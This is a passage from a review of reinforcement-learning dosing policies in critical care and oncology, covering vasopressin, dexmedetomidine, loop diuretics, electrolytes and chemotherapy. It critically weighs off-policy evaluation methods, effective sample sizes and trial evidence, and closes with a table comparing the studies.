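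*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a newer trial that directly tests when to start vasopressin, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending vasopressin once the total dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and recommending it only once that dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

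VASSPR doesn't test the OVISS rule. If the lower threshold saves lives, the trial will support starting vasopressin sooner, but by a simple threshold rather than a learned rule. To show that the learned rule adds something, a trial would have to compare it with such a threshold. Detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36% would take about 3,000 patients. The gain over a good threshold would probably be smaller, so detecting it would take even more.

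The developers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

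### Dexmedetomidine and delirium

Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in intensive care. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy with conservative Q-learning on 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul. The policy chose a dose every six hours. The reward was 1 for a stay without delirium and −1 if delirium occurred. On average, the policy's doses were roughly half the clinicians' doses.

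The two evaluation methods disagreed about whether it was an improvement.

| Estimated return, Seoul | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.28 | −0.48 |

The second method's estimate for the policy is nearly worthless because its effective sample size was about 3 patients. Its estimate for the clinicians is much more reliable because every patient received the clinicians' doses. A return of 0.28 also fits the 32% of admissions in which delirium occurred. FQE therefore seems to have underestimated the clinicians by about 0.33, three-quarters of the 0.44 gain it estimated for the policy.

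The researchers also tested the policy on 274 admissions in Salzburg, where it scored better by both methods. But the effective sample size was only 8, and the Salzburg records lacked the bedside delirium checks used in Seoul, so the researchers had to infer delirium from the drugs patients received. They say the policy needs further evaluation on larger datasets before any prospective study.

### Loop diuretics

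*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* avoided this problem by recommending few changes to practice. It used data from 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan to study whether to give patients a loop diuretic, which removes excess fluid, each day. The program grouped patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, it left the decision to the doctor because neither choice seemed to affect survival much. In another 22, it recommended what most doctors already did.

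The study's effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 test stays, about a thousand times that of the dexmedetomidine study. Without the rule that left some decisions to doctors, the researchers couldn't find any policy they could evaluate reliably. The final policy lowered estimated mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for that reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points.

Nearly all of this gain came from the two remaining states, where the policy always gave the drug and doctors gave it about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 stays that included either state, the policy lowered estimated deaths from 3.8% to 2.2%, a very large effect for one more diuretic decision a day. These patients tended to be older and have mildly impaired kidneys, so doctors may have withheld the drug for reasons the records only partly capture. The two states would suit a small trial because doctors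 already disagree about whether to give the drug in them.

### Potassium, magnesium and phosphate

In *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (2022), Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues studied supplements of potassium, magnesium and phosphate. They trained policies on records from 13,234 hospital visits in Pennsylvania and checked them on intensive-care records from Boston. Clinicians had given 73% of potassium supplements when the patient's level was already normal or high. The policies recommended over 60% fewer potassium and magnesium supplements, and recommended tablets instead of infusions more often.

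The reward penalised both abnormal levels and the cost of treatment, so a reduction was likely. FQE estimated higher rewards for the policies, but it can't show that patients' levels would have stayed safe. The paper's claimed saving of $790 per visit also needs checking, because total costs fell from $519,000 to $156,000 for 6,164 patients, a saving of about $59 each.

A hospital may not need a learned policy to achieve this. *Green-Lyte* (2026) describes a cancer centre that gave its intensive-care staff written criteria for when and how to replace electrolytes. Staff then prescribed significantly fewer supplements and gave more of them by mouth. The study had no control group, but it compared real prescriptions from before and after the change.

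### Chemotherapy

Cancer drugs are a harder case because a program has to weigh tumour growth against side effects over weeks or months. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, a 2021 master's thesis, first used Q-learning on mathematical models of three kinds of patient: young adults, pregnant women, and elderly people with other illnesses. It then combined conservative Q-learning with MOPO, the method that penalises uncertain predictions, to train a policy on records of real colon cancer patients.

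With simulated tumours, a program can try doses that no doctor would give, but its recommendations depend on the equations used in the simulation. The second approach uses data from real patients, but the thesis could only compare its recommended doses with those the patients had received and predict the rewards. Its worked example covers six treatment cycles, so a hospital would need many more patients than for hourly dosing to collect the same number of decisions. The thesis concludes that its model could support junior cancer doctors, but these tests fall well short of establishing that.

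### Learned policies and feedback controllers

None of these studies gave patients the doses that its policy recommended. Some other warfarin programs have reached clinical use. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025) reviews 14 studies and reports that the share of INRs in the target range rose from 47.5% to 61.1% in the few that put a program into practice. The review covers machine learning of all kinds, so this isn't necessarily evidence for reinforcement learning. Only three of the 14 studies reported safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

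Trials of automatic anaesthesia are also easy to mistake for tests of learned policies. A conventional controller for the anaesthetic propofol works like the PID controllers in insulin pumps, but uses a brain-activity monitor instead of a glucose sensor. It doesn't require patient records or a reward. A successful trial of such a controller supports automatic dosing, but doesn't show that a policy learned from past treatment is safe.

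| Drug | Data | Test | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin | 14,453 patients, 232 US hospitals | Importance sampling; deaths by agreement with the rule | Lower odds of death when care matched, in three outside datasets |
| Warfarin | 28,232 patients from four trials | Clinic results by agreement with the policy | About equal to simple dosing rules |
| Heparin | Intensive-care records from Boston | Q-values by agreement with the policy | Higher estimated values when care matched |
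| Dexmedetomidine | 2,805 admissions, Seoul and Salzburg | FQE and importance sampling | Conflicting estimates in the main dataset |
| Loop diuretics | 36,570 hospital stays, Michigan | Importance sampling on a later year's patients | Estimated deaths of 5.7% instead of 6.2% |
| Electrolytes | 13,234 visits in Pennsylvania, plus Boston records | FQE | Over 60% fewer potassium and magnesium supplements recommended |
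| Chemotherapy | Simulated patients and colon cancer records | Simulation; comparison with recorded doses | Predicted rewards only |
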